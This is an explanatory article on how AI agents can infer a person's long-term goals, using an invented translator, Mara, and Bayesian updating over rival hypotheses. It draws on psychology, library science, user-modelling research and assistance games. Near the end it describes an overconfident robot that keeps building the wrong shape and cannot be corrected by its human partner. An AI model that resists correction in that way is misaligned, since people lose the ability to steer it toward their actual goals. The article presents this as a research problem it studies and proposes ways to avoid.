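# How AI agents can infer a person's long-term goals by forming and testing hypotheses

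## What a long-term goal is, and how finding it differs from clarifying a task

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone by taking its own steps, such as searching, writing, booking and sending messages. One agent can now serve the same person for months and draw on a record of earlier sessions. But people ask for one thing at a time and seldom mention what all of it is for, so the agent can carry out every request well and still work against what the person is trying to achieve. This problem rarely arises in a single job. Goal inference is the attempt to work out that larger purpose. A careful way to do it is to treat each guess as a hypothesis, compare it with competing guesses, and look for answers or behaviour that could prove it wrong.

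The person on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, also uses the word for Anthropic itself and for businesses that build on Claude. For a personal agent, the relevant principal is the user. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to look beyond a user's "immediate desires" to the "final goals" behind them. For example, somebody who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. They also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. A working program is only one step removed from the request to fix a bug. A person's long-term goals are several steps further removed, and they are both more useful to know and easier to get wrong.

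### From a request to a lasting aim

A long-term goal is an aim that outlasts any one task or project and gives several of them their purpose. There is usually a project between a person's request and such a goal. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who looks into a city they have never visited, updates a spreadsheet to see whether they can afford to move there, and texts their partner about the schools. These tasks belong to one project, a relocation, which may in turn serve the long-term goal of building a stable home for a growing family.

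Sapkota and colleagues built Tempo, a system that tries to infer the levels of this hierarchy from screenshots of everyday computer use. Their version has four levels. Operations are single clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. Actions are short runs of operations with one intent, and activities are recurring patterns of actions with a common motive. These three come from Activity Theory, a psychological account that sorts behaviour by its purpose. The researchers added a fourth level, strivings, because an activity is still tied to a particular setting and period.

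One action can serve several activities, and one activity can serve several strivings, so some systems store the links as a graph. The person with the spreadsheet might also be leaving a community where they no longer belong, and their clicks would look the same. Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data or better models cannot always settle which explanation is right, so Tempo lets its users correct what it has inferred.

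The word "striving" comes from the psychologist Robert Emmons, whose *Personal Strivings* (1986) defined strivings as "recurrent goals that a person is characteristically trying to accomplish", or aims that a person keeps returning to across different settings. Psychologists identify strivings by asking people to list them. In *A Three‐Domain Personality Analysis of a Mentally Tough Athlete*, researchers asked a footballer they call Wade to list at least ten things he was typically trying to do in football, such as "trying to support my teammates". They told him to leave out one-time concerns and to ignore how well he was succeeding.

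In *Gods and Goals*, Emmons (2008) adds two points about strivings that complicate an agent's work. The first is that strivings are never fully satisfied. Saving for a house ends when the person buys one, while trying to give one's family security never ends. Both are long-term goals, since saving for a house can take years and shape dozens of smaller decisions, but only the second is a striving. Emmons also says that strivings reflect what people are trying to do, not necessarily what they are doing. Someone may try for years to write a novel and leave almost no trace of it on a computer, so an agent that learns only from behaviour would conclude that the novel did not matter.

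Long-term goals can also change, so a correct inference about them can become outdated. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that most work on conversations with AI assumes a definite goal and an unchanging user, which is reasonable within a session but not over months, as people's circumstances and higher-level goals shift.

### Mara asks for more clients

Mara is a freelance translator who asks her agent to find her more clients. She is invented, and so are all the numbers attached to her. From what it has seen so far, the agent considers three goals she might have:

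- H1: she is saving for a house (probability 0.5).
- H2: she is saving to retrain for another profession (0.3).
- H3: she wants to build an agency (0.2).

Each of these goals would explain the request, but each calls for different clients. A translator who wants to buy a house needs the best-paid steady work. One who wants to retrain needs work that leaves days free for courses. One who wants to build an agency needs clients with more text than one person can translate, even if the first jobs pay badly.

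The agent could ask Mara, "Which languages should I offer?" This is task clarification, which means asking for missing information that the agent needs to carry out the current request. To learn about her long-term goals, it could also ask, "Would you refuse a well-paid two-year contract that left you no free weekdays?" Nobody has offered her such a contract, and the agent can start looking for clients without the answer. The two questions differ in what is unknown, when the answer becomes useful, whether Mara can readily supply it, and what would show the agent that it had misunderstood her.

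### What is missing, and when the answer pays off

In task clarification, the request is missing information. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured how such gaps affect software work. They had the language model GPT-5 rewrite each of 500 reports of faults in real programs three times, leaving out certain kinds of information, such as the error message or the behaviour the reporter expected. A coding agent then attempted 700 of the rewritten reports and succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full text. The missing details affected the task at hand, so an answer to a good question would have helped immediately.

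Once the agent knows Mara's languages, rates and fields, it can do everything she asked without knowing her long-term goal, which is her reason for making the request. Knowing that goal may improve today's search only a little, but it would help more later, when she asks whether to raise her rates, take on a colleague's overflow or renew a software licence for three years. An agent that judges each question only by its use to the current task may never ask about that goal. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this failure.

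Current agents do poorly even at clarifying a task, which is easier than finding a long-term goal. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for various types of users, who leave some of their requirements unstated. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the whole benchmark, 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

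*iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, distinguishes missing details that an agent could find in the user's history from those that only the user can supply. By default, even the best agents asked for at most 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply. Adding a separate clarification step raised both that share and the success rate, but it also led to more needless questions. Mara's goal fits neither category, because her history contains evidence of the goal but doesn't state it, and she may not know all of it herself.

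### Whether the principal can supply the answer

Mara knows which languages she translates, but even when clarifying a task, agents ask some questions that people cannot answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared answerable and unanswerable questions and found that the answerable ones tended to concern things users can observe. For example, a person who reports a fault can say what web address appears in the error message, but not what state the cache manager is in. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer, so they did not measure what a living person could say. Still, the advice to ask about things people can see for themselves also applies well to long-term goals. It is one reason to ask Mara about weekdays and a contract instead of her purpose in life.

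The difficulty in stating goals goes beyond finding the right words. Emmons took strivings to be consciously accessible, and people can certainly list some. But *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) found that business students left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own. Sometimes people have not yet formed a goal that they could recognise.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) names this last case in its taxonomy of user intent. The paper reviews 198 interactive systems from human-computer interaction research and classifies how each one handles what its user wants, using six properties of an intent: how far-reaching it is, what it leaves open, how firmly the user is committed to it, how directly the user expresses it, who shaped it, and how long the system goes on acting on it. The second property matters most here,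 because an intent can be incomplete in three ways.

An intent is *underconstrained* when any reasonable choice would satisfy the user. Mara probably does not mind what order the agent writes to publishers in, so it should pick one and let her change it. An intent is *underexpressed* when the user has a definite answer but has not conveyed it, as with Mara's languages. Here the agent should ask, or propose an answer for her to confirm. An intent is *indeterminate* when the user cares about the answer but has not decided on it. If the agent showed her some alternatives, she would form a preference by accepting one and rejecting another. The first case calls for specifying the intent, the second for communicating it and the third for discovering it, but a follow-up question can look the same in all three.

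The third case is awkward for goal inference. By listing H1, H2 and H3, the agent assumes that Mara already has one of these goals and that its task is to find out which. If she is still making up her mind, the question about weekdays helps her form an answer more than it reveals one. Ram and colleagues note that when a user picks from candidates offered by a system, different candidates would have led to a different intent. If the agent put its three hypotheses to Mara while she was undecided, it could end up recording its own suggestion as her goal.

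They also found that almost none of the systems distinguish a tentative wish from a settled intention. This distinction differs from the agent's own uncertainty. The agent might be nearly sure that Mara is thinking of an agency while Mara herself is only toying with the idea. The review covers writing, coding, design and similar creative work, and its most far-reaching intents are things like the finished app a user wants built. People also have longer-term aims, which this literature does not cover.

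The best evidence on whether people would welcome help discovering what they want comes from a small study of how professionals hand over long pieces of work. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers to imagine a project lasting several months and write two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for a capable AI. Participants had 20 minutes for each brief, the order varied between them, and an interview followed.

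The briefs for the AI were about twice as long as those for colleagues, averaging 346 words against 175. Both kinds stated the project's motive and goals. Participants let colleagues decide how to do the work, trusting them to read between the lines. These briefs are the compass in the paper's title, while the briefs for the AI were more like railway tracks. All the participants prescribed particular outputs for the AI, half dictated which sources to use, and many set conditions under which it had to stop and check in. They expected the AI to follow instructions literally and miss their intent, and to "steamroll" ahead where a colleague would pause.

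One interviewee said that people often "don't necessarily have a clear picture" of what they want at the start. Another wanted an AI that guided its user through writing the brief and resolved ambiguities along the way, and a third wished the AI would stop and ask "what is it you really want?" The detailed instructions were therefore partly a defence against agents that do not ask, and an agent that reads them as a full statement of the user's wishes has misunderstood why the user wrote them.

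The study supports only part of what goal inference needs. All 16 participants worked at one institution, had long experience with AI tools and were used to writing specifications. Nobody ran the briefs, so we don't know which style would have produced better work, and the participants had in mind models that newer ones have since surpassed. Most importantly, they said they wanted help finding out what a *project* should produce. The study doesn't establish whether they would also want the agent to ask what the project was for in their lives, and some of them might well not.

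### What would show the agent wrong

A coding agent finds out quickly when it has misunderstood a task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the repaired program passed all of its tests. Mara has no test suite, but she will notice within the hour if the agent advertises her in the wrong language.

The agent can hold a mistaken belief about Mara's goal for months. Suppose it decides she is saving for a house and finds her well-paid jobs, which she accepts with thanks. It may take her thanks as a sign that it was right. But she would also have accepted good jobs if she were saving for courses or for the first year's costs of an agency, so her approval is little evidence of which goal she has. To find out, the agent must look at situations where her choice would depend on which of the three goals she has.

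The first is probability as a degree of belief. The 0.5 beside H1 is how strongly the agent believes, on present evidence, that Mara is saving for a house, not the share of all translators who are. At 0.5, the agent should be as willing to bet on the house as against it. The three figures add up to 1 because the example assumes that exactly one of the goals is hers, so if the agent raises the probability of one, it must lower the combined probability of the other two. A real person may have two of these goals at once, or a fourth that the agent never thought of.

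A rival hypothesis is a different explanation of the same evidence. The agent gains nothing by telling "she is saving for a house" apart from "she is saving for a flat" if both lead to the same expectations and advice. The hypothesis that she wants to retrain is a real rival, because it explains the request just as well as the house does but would make a two-year contract without free weekdays a bad idea.

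Falsification means looking for evidence against a hypothesis, not only evidence that supports it. Suppose the agent estimates that the probability of Mara answering "yes, I would refuse" is 0.1 if she is saving for a house, 0.8 if she means to retrain, and 0.6 if she wants to build an agency, which also takes time. A "yes" would then be strong evidence against the house, which the agent currently thinks is the most likely goal, but would do much less to separate retraining from the agency. The answer "German and Spanish" to the question about languages is about as likely under each goal, so it would improve the advertisement but hardly change the agent's beliefs about her goal.

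Under the strictest form of falsification, one contrary observation permanently rules out a hypothesis. Answers about people's lives are rarely that conclusive. Mara might be saving for a house and still refuse the contract because she looks after her father on Wednesdays, and the agent uses the 0.1 to allow for reasons like this. It should set that figure before it asks, because once it has heard the "yes", it can always think up a reason why somebody saving for a house would turn the contract down. If it rescues the hypothesis from every answer in this way, the hypothesis can't help it decide which clients to look for.

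## Forming hypotheses from what the principal says and does

The question about the two-year contract can distinguish between the three goals on the agent's list, but it helps little if Mara's actual goal isn't among them. If she were saving to take a year off and look after her father, the agent would still read her answer as evidence about a house, retraining or an agency. To draw up the list, an agent can ask Mara why she wants what she asks for, or look for patterns in her earlier conversations, her emails and what appears on her screen.

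### Asking why

*Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes laddering, an interview technique that market researchers use to trace small choices to larger purposes. The theory is that people want a product's features for their consequences, and want those consequences because of something they value. The interviewer starts with a difference the person has noticed between products, asks which side of it they prefer, and then asks "Why is that important to you?" about the preference and each answer that follows. In a study of salty snacks, one woman started with flavoured chips and their strong taste. She said the taste made her eat less, which kept her from getting fat and gave her a better figure, and her last answer was self-esteem.

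A ladder for Mara might have these rungs:

- more clients
- a steadier income
- money put aside every month
- depending less on what other people decide

The last rung sounds like a striving, since she could pursue it all her life without finishing. But the agent can't tell from it which clients to look for, because several goals would fit it. A house would free her from landlords, a new profession would free her from a trade she thinks is shrinking, and an agency would free her from taking whatever job turns up. The goal the agent needs lies between the last two rungs, and Mara skipped it. If the agent goes back and asks what the money is for, she might say "a house, maybe, or a course". The agent would then have H1 and H2, but wouldn't yet know which is right.

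People often can't answer the next "why". Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking what would happen without the thing in question, or why the person doesn't do the opposite. One interviewee said they bought 12-ounce bottles of wine cooler out of habit, but when asked about 16-ounce bottles, explained that the drink would get warm, they would pour the rest away, and they didn't want to waste the family's money. Interviewers can also ask about the last real occasion, compare the present with a few years ago, ask why friends do the same thing, or stay silent. If the subject becomes too personal, they can return to it later. They can also disclose something personal about themselves, usually invented, which Reynolds and Gutman call the most dangerous option. An agent shouldn't do this, because it would be lying to the person it works for.

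A typical laddering interview takes 60 to 75 minutes, and about a quarter of interviewees can't get beyond one ladder. An agent that serves someone for months can spread the questions out and compare ladders that start from different requests. Reynolds and Gutman typically interview 50 or 60 people and look for links that several of them make. With only one principal, comparing that person's ladders is the nearest substitute. If Mara's questions about rates, software and holidays all lead to putting money aside, the agent has stronger evidence that saving matters to her than one ladder would give.

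Librarians face a similar problem. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) distinguishes four levels of need behind a question someone brings to a librarian. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably can't put into words. The conscious need is a rambling description in their head. The formalized need is a clear statement of what they want to know, and the compromised need is that statement recast to fit what they expect the library to deliver. People tend to arrive with a compromised need, and the librarian works back from it to the underlying need in a reference interview. "Find me more clients" is a compromised need too, if Mara has trimmed a larger wish to what she thinks an agent can do.

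Taylor's librarians tried to establish the subject of the question, the person's motive and background, how the question fitted the library's files, and what sort of answer the person would accept. Taylor thought the motive was "probably the most critical", since it could alter the whole inquiry. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* grew into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Someone else wanted to check whether a certain place existed but turned out to need information on rat repellents. Taylor observed that people often can't define what they want but can explain why they need it.

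That seems to contradict the market researchers' finding that interviewees often couldn't say why. The difference is probably that the person who wanted *Aviation Week* had to give only one reason, the proposal it was for, while an interviewer using a ladder asks for the reason behind each reason until they reach a value. An agent should therefore expect Mara's answer to the first "why" to be informative and her answer to the third to be vague.

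Taylor worked from taped conversations with specialist librarians, whose clients were unusually motivated, and said that no quantitative data on the process existed. *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer* (Goldin, 2026) describes "neutral questioning", a method that Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney published in 1986. A librarian using this method asks about the circumstances behind a question and what the information is for, without guessing at the topic. An agent that opens with "Is this for a house?" is already guessing. Dewdney's field research gives the approach some support, since it found that people got more helpful answers from librarians trained in neutral questioning.

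### From screenshots to statements about a person

An agent can't interview its principal every day, but with permission it can watch them work. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that turns such records into a general user model, a collection of plain-language statements about one person, each with a score for how well the evidence supports it. It works in five steps:

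1. **Observe.** When the person types or clicks, the software takes a screenshot, and a model that reads images writes down what was on the screen and what the person did.
2. **Audit.** A language model compares the new material with what the person has been willing to share before, and blocks anything they wouldn't expect the system to keep, such as a banking password.
3. **Propose.** The model writes out its reasoning, then a statement, then a support score from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. A wedding invitation on the screen fully supports "is invited to a wedding", while "needs to buy or rent a suit" gets 0.4.
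4. **Retrieve.** A search finds older statements on the same subject.
5. **Revise.** The model rewrites the older statements in the light of the new one and scores them again, up or down.

The lead author's own model included two statements with scores of 6, one that its owner viewed ice cream recipes while writing and another that the same person had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revision step combined them into "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and scored that 10. The new statement is stronger than either of the old ones, yet its score is higher. That can be reasonable when two pieces of evidence agree, but the score is a language model's estimate of how well its own statement is supported, not a calculated value.

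When the system retrieves statements, it discounts older ones by multiplying their relevance by exp(−2αt), where t is the statement's age in days and α is the model's estimate of how quickly the statement goes out of date. With α at 0.1, a statement keeps 82% of its relevance after one day and about 0.2% after thirty. At that rate, the system would be unlikely to retrieve in May a goal it had inferred in March, unless new evidence had renewed it. Applications can switch the discount off when they query the model, and an agent looking for long-term goals probably should.

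Shaikh and colleagues first tested the system on email. Eighteen people each supplied their last 200 messages and judged whether statements about them were true. They accepted 76% of the full system's statements, and 74% and 73% of those from two reduced versions. The versions differed more in the accuracy of their support scores, which the researchers measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the support score and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). A statement with a support score of 0.8 has a squared gap of 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false, so a lower Brier score is better. The full system's Brier score was 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that revised statements without searching for related ones. Participants accepted every statement with the top support score, and most of the error came from low scores on true statements. In a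 second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They accepted 79% of the statements they judged, and the Brier score was 0.28.

Shaikh and colleagues describe the system as well calibrated in both studies, which is generous. Scoring every statement at 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the statements were true, and the screen result is worse than that. The email result is better, but scoring every statement at 0.76 would have given about 0.18. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, and the scores can still help an agent choose which statements to look into. But the agent shouldn't use them in a calculation like Mara's, which needs real degrees of belief.

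The statements can also be about the wrong person. One participant's model gave a fairly high score to an interest that came from a phishing email. Other models overemphasized a single hobby or a recent purchase. A translator would be an especially hard case because much of the text on her screen is written by other people. If Mara spends a week translating a bank's mortgage brochure, a system like this could easily conclude that she is buying a house.

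### From behaviour to motives

Most statements in a general user model concern what a person does, knows or likes. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer why people behave as they do. They object that earlier systems group evidence by similarity, when behaviours with a common motive may look nothing alike. For example, someone might switch between three note-taking apps, spend an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandon a half-written outline. Together, these suggest a person who enjoys setting up productivity systems more than using them.

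Their method starts from factual observations. A language model groups observations that form a pattern or conflict with each other, then writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group. One observation can support several insights, or none. The model then groups the insights the same way, as new evidence, forming what the researchers call a lattice. For computer use, they set three layers: observations, insights within a day, and insights across days. Each final insight is linked to its evidence and lists the contexts in which it applies.

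The same method works on conversation history. In the researchers' example, a user called Amy asks ChatGPT to make part of her paper more theoretically grounded, rejects the result as "too pretentious", and keeps changing the chatbot's wording to match her own tone. From one conversation, the model infers that she wants to write faster with AI but that this conflicts with her strong personal voice. From several, it infers that she wants to appear theoretically sophisticated but worries about seeming inaccessible, and it applies this only to how she presents academic work. Mara's third hypothesis could come from a similar history. If she asked one day what agencies pay their subcontractors and another day how to check a colleague's translation, the two questions together would suggest that she has an agency in mind, though either alone would be weak evidence.

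To evaluate the insights, Zhao and colleagues recorded the screens of nine people for at least four days and collected 174 ratings to compare the insights with statements from a general user model. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave the insights an average of 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, and the statements −0.37. For accuracy, the insights averaged 1.30 and the statements 1.72. The researchers conclude that the extra depth doesn't sacrifice accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). With only nine people, that is weak evidence that accuracy didn't suffer. Interpretation is likely to be riskier than description, as the researchers acknowledge, and the insights' lower average accuracy is consistent with that.

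They also tested whether insights help an agent. Twelve other people rated actions that an agent proposed for their own tasks. Half of the proposals drew on insights about the person, and half on relevant facts about the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 out of 7 for usefulness on the immediate task. For meeting the person's underlying needs, the proposals based on insights scored 4.60 and the others 3.84. For example, one student had to write a long report, and according to the insights, she switched between platforms when work felt uncertain. The agent proposed dividing the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks, while the comparison agent proposed an outline. Participants rated the proposals before the agent had carried any of them out, but the ratings are the most direct evidence so far that knowing why somebody does something changes what an agent should offer.

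The system's errors came from inferring too much from too little evidence. One participant found the insights about her skewed because the system had observed her only during spring break. Another agreed with the system that cooking with friends was in tension with his research, but did not accept that this was bad for him.

Insights about motives are also not quite hypotheses about goals. A typical insight is that a participant takes charge when helping others but avoids decisions about her own career. An agent could use that, for instance by raising career decisions well before they are due, but it still wouldn't know what career she wants.

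### From activities to strivings

Tempo, the system that sorts computer use into operations, actions, activities and strivings, goes further and tries to identify what people are working towards. Before it records anything, its user answers twelve questions. Five cover the person's roles, an ordinary weekday, what takes up their time and energy, sources of stress, and recent or coming changes. Six cover what matters or worries them most in work, relationships, personal growth, health, finances and education, and the last is for anything else that would help. None is directly about goals, though the one about finances comes close. Mara might well answer it with "getting a deposit together", and any striving Tempo then inferred about a house would partly repeat what she had told it.

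A model extracts operations from the screenshots and groups them into actions, starting a new action wherever the purpose seems to change, even if the user stays in the same program. For example, it grouped messaging a friend about football, searching for Gareth Bale's retirement and reading his biography into one action. Tempo records which actions follow each other, occur together or overlap in time, and uses these links and similarity of meaning to propose activities. A second pass matches the proposed activities with existing ones. The model then drafts strivings from the activities and checks its draft against Emmons's criteria, merging duplicates and splitting any strivings that are too broad.

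Over several days, the lead author watched classical music performances, ordered food, researched health-monitoring services for family members and followed election news. Tempo combined these into an activity it described as managing homesickness and cultural identity. From that activity and the health-monitoring research, it inferred a striving to preserve family connections while living abroad. This reading is plausible for someone who lives abroad, but the same meals and concerts would not suggest homesickness in someone who had never left home.

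Users can correct the result by rewriting a description, moving an activity to another striving, merging two entries, or removing one. The lead author found that Tempo had filed messages about ethics paperwork and paper coordination under a community engagement activity, which supported a striving to build professional visibility. After the author removed that activity, Tempo moved the messages to a research activity and merged two strivings into one. Tempo keeps the user's edited wording exactly, and software checks prevent later rounds of inference from relabelling, merging or deleting an edited entry. This protects the user's account of themselves from the model, but an edited entry can also remain after the user has given up the goal it describes. Sapkota and colleagues therefore suggest that future systems ask users to revisit old strivings.

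Tempo ran for a week on 14 people's computers, alongside two reduced versions that worked from the same screenshots. One lacked the self-description, and the other also lacked the hierarchy and inferred strivings directly from observations. Afterwards, the participants rated the strivings without knowing which version had produced them.

| | Full Tempo | No self-description | No self-description or hierarchy |
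|---|---|---|---|
| Strivings rated accurate | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| Set reflects "what matters to me" (−3 to +3) | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Average number of strivings per person | 4.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

Accuracy hardly varied, so neither the self-description nor the hierarchy is needed to produce statements that people accept as true. With the self-description, participants agreed that 87% of individual strivings captured something that currently mattered to them, compared with 73% without it. The hierarchy made no significant difference to individual strivings, but it made the set more representative of the person's aims, even though the set was smaller. For a participant who was developing a game, the version without either addition produced the statement that he was refining its "juice" and mechanical impact through playtesting. The full version produced the statement that he was trying to establish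 a professional identity outside his formal studies. Both can be true, but only the second would help an agent decide whether to suggest an internship.

No version had the self-description without the hierarchy, so we can't tell whether twelve questions and a simple list would have done as well. The "week" also amounted to only about three hours of active screen time for the median participant, who had 1,498 processed screenshots (Sapkota and colleagues equate 500 with roughly an hour). It is impressive that people recognised lasting aims in so little material, but it also suggests that the self-description, and the model's general knowledge of what students and researchers tend to want, contributed a good deal to the results.

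In the editing comparison, the same participants corrected strivings in two interfaces. One showed each striving in a hierarchy with the activities and actions behind it, and the other showed only the raw screenshots. With the hierarchy, 93% said they could understand why the system had produced each striving, compared with 43% with the screenshots. All of them found the evidence useful with the hierarchy, and 71% did with the screenshots. The strivings came from different versions of Tempo, so the interface may not explain the whole difference. Two of the 14 participants preferred the screenshots, which they found simpler or more complete. Everyone edited in a single session after the recording had ended, so the study doesn't show whether keeping people's edits improves later inferences.

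One participant could tell that a striving was wrong but not what should replace it, and wanted the system to offer "a couple options". This is a practical reason for an agent to keep several hypotheses about a goal, since a person may recognise the right one even if they couldn't have written it themselves.

Tempo made three kinds of error repeatedly. One was reading too much into the self-description, and one participant had to point out that they were not moving into software engineering. The design makes this mistake more likely because the self-description informs every stage, starting with transcription. If Mara mentions a house once, that remark can affect how the model describes her screen, groups her actions and names her strivings. Several levels of evidence would then seem to agree independently, when their agreement comes from that one remark.

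Tempo also merged unrelated activities because they looked alike or happened at about the same time. Sapkota and colleagues think that requiring more evidence before showing a striving would help. Tempo also over-represented work, because more of people's work than of their private lives happened on the computer it watched. Participants said that relationships and health were central to their goals, but little of either appeared on screen. Similarly, an agent on Mara's laptop would see every invoice but miss the Sunday afternoons she spends looking at houses. Some participants also behaved differently because they knew Tempo was recording.

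### What current assistants can see

The assistants that companies now sell draw on narrower but more personal records. A forerunner, ChatGPT Pulse, appeared in September 2025 and prepared updates from a user's chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, 2025). Simo, writing as OpenAI's applications chief in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, said Pulse also connected to email and would learn the user's goals over time. Anthropic (2026) released a research preview of a newer assistant, Claude Duet, on 21 October. In November it introduced Personal Finance, a beta feature that lets subscribers in the United States link bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. Siegler (2026), who has tried Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, writes in *Profoundly Proactive* that the new assistants monitor a person's inbox, calendar and to-do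 list to work out what to prompt them about.

Financial records would show things that screenshots often miss, because people also pay for things they care about when they are away from their screens. They would help less than expected with Mara, because a monthly transfer to savings could be for the house, the courses or an agency's first-year costs. A fee to a training provider would favour retraining, but she could also be improving her legal terminology to win better clients.

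### One behaviour, many goals

Other systems face the same difficulty, because most of what people do in a day is about equally likely under many goals and so does little to show which ones they have. The agent would learn little more from seeing Mara accept well-paid work for a hundred days than for ten. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, juggling administrative tasks looks like overcommitment if the model also considers that the person is volunteering for more duties, but like procrastination if it considers their pile of unfinished priorities instead.

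High accuracy ratings don't show that a striving explains a participant's behaviour better than another would, and participants didn't choose between competing explanations of the same actions in any of the three projects. Mara, for example, could truthfully accept all of "is trying to build financial security", "is preparing for a change" and "wants more control over her work".

Observing a person therefore helps an agent think of possible goals, including some the person wouldn't have thought to mention, but it seldom shows which is right. One exception would be if Mara signed a contract to buy a house. The agent could then be nearly certain about H1, but she would already have made most of the decisions it could have helped with.

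## Keeping rival hypotheses and revising them

An agent's observations usually fit several goals, and the agent often has to act before it knows which is right. The simplest policy would be to pick the most likely goal and discard the others. Suppose somebody offers Mara the two-year contract. On an arbitrary scale, it is worth 10 to her if she is saving for a house, −10 if she means to retrain, since she would have no days left for courses, and 0 if she wants an agency. Carrying on with short jobs is worth 3 whichever goal she has.

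An agent that assumed her goal was the house would tell her to sign. An agent that considered all three goals would weight the value of signing under each goal by that goal's probability, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = 2. It would recommend the short jobs even though the house is the most likely goal, because signing would do so much harm if she means to retrain that its expected value is lower.

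### What an answer does to the probabilities

If the agent asks Mara whether she would refuse such a contract, it can revise its probabilities with Bayes' rule. For each goal, it multiplies the probability it held before by the chance of her answer if that goal were hers. It then divides by the total for all the goals, so that the results add up to 1:

P(goal | answer) = P(answer | goal) × P(goal) ÷ (the sum of the same product over every goal on the list)

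| Goal | Before | Chance of "yes" | Product | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, house | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| H2, retraining | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| H3, agency | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The products for "yes" add up to 0.41, so the probability of the retraining hypothesis becomes 0.24 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.59. If the answer is "no", the agent instead uses the chance of a "no" under each hypothesis (0.9, 0.2 and 0.4).

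A "yes" makes retraining the most likely goal but leaves the house with a probability of 0.12. If Mara asks about mortgages a month later, that probability can rise again. If the agent had deleted the house as a hypothesis or rounded its probability down to zero, no later evidence could have raised it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

The agent should update the new probabilities with the next answer only if that answer is new evidence. If the agent asks about the contract again in different words and applies the same figures to a second "yes", the probability of retraining rises from 0.59 to 0.71, although the agent has learned only that Mara is consistent.

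Overconfidence can also make an agent impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. Only the person knows which shape they want. Once two blocks are stacked, the first shape, which is the one the person wants, requires the next block to go at the side. The second allows it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that people simply build efficiently, so it expects a side block every time from someone who wants the first shape and half the time from someone who wants the second.

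A side block doubles the odds in favour of the right shape, but that may not be enough. If the robot gave that shape a probability of 0.30, the side block raises it only to 0.46, and the robot still completes the wrong one. A block on top would mislead it further. Whenever the robot starts by giving the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, the person has no move that will stop it from completing that shape.

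Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves knowing how it will interpret them. A side block then counts as a deliberate signal for the shape that needs one. In games where every goal has such a distinguishing move, the person can communicate their goal regardless of what the robot believed at the start. Mara can tell an agent her goal, but an agent that only watched her accept well-paid jobs would, like the first robot, be unable to tell which of the three goals she had, since she would accept those jobs under any of them.

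### The assistance game

The block task is a small assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine pursue the person's goal, which only the person knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model its standard form. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal, θ. The human knows θ, and the robot knows only how probable each possible θ is. At each step, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other one did. The best pair of strategies is the pair with the highest expected total reward:

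E[ Σ γᵗ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) ]

Here, s is the state at step t, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and robot's actions, R is the reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The assistance game is a response to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what reward a person is pursuing by watching them act. A robot that inferred a person's desire for morning coffee and adopted it would try to get coffee for itself, whereas in an assistance game it tries to get coffee for the person. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone, but a robot that watches someone make one quick cup doesn't learn where the spare coffee is. It might learn more if the person explained and it could ask what a button is for. Designers don't have to program teaching or asking as separate aims, because both the person and the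 robot benefit when the robot knows the goal. Asking a question can be the robot's best move even if it brings no immediate reward, as long as the answer is likely to improve later actions enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of teaching in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would take that as a clear preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. People therefore have a reason to act differently when they know a machine is learning from them, and an agent that ignores this will misread their preferences.

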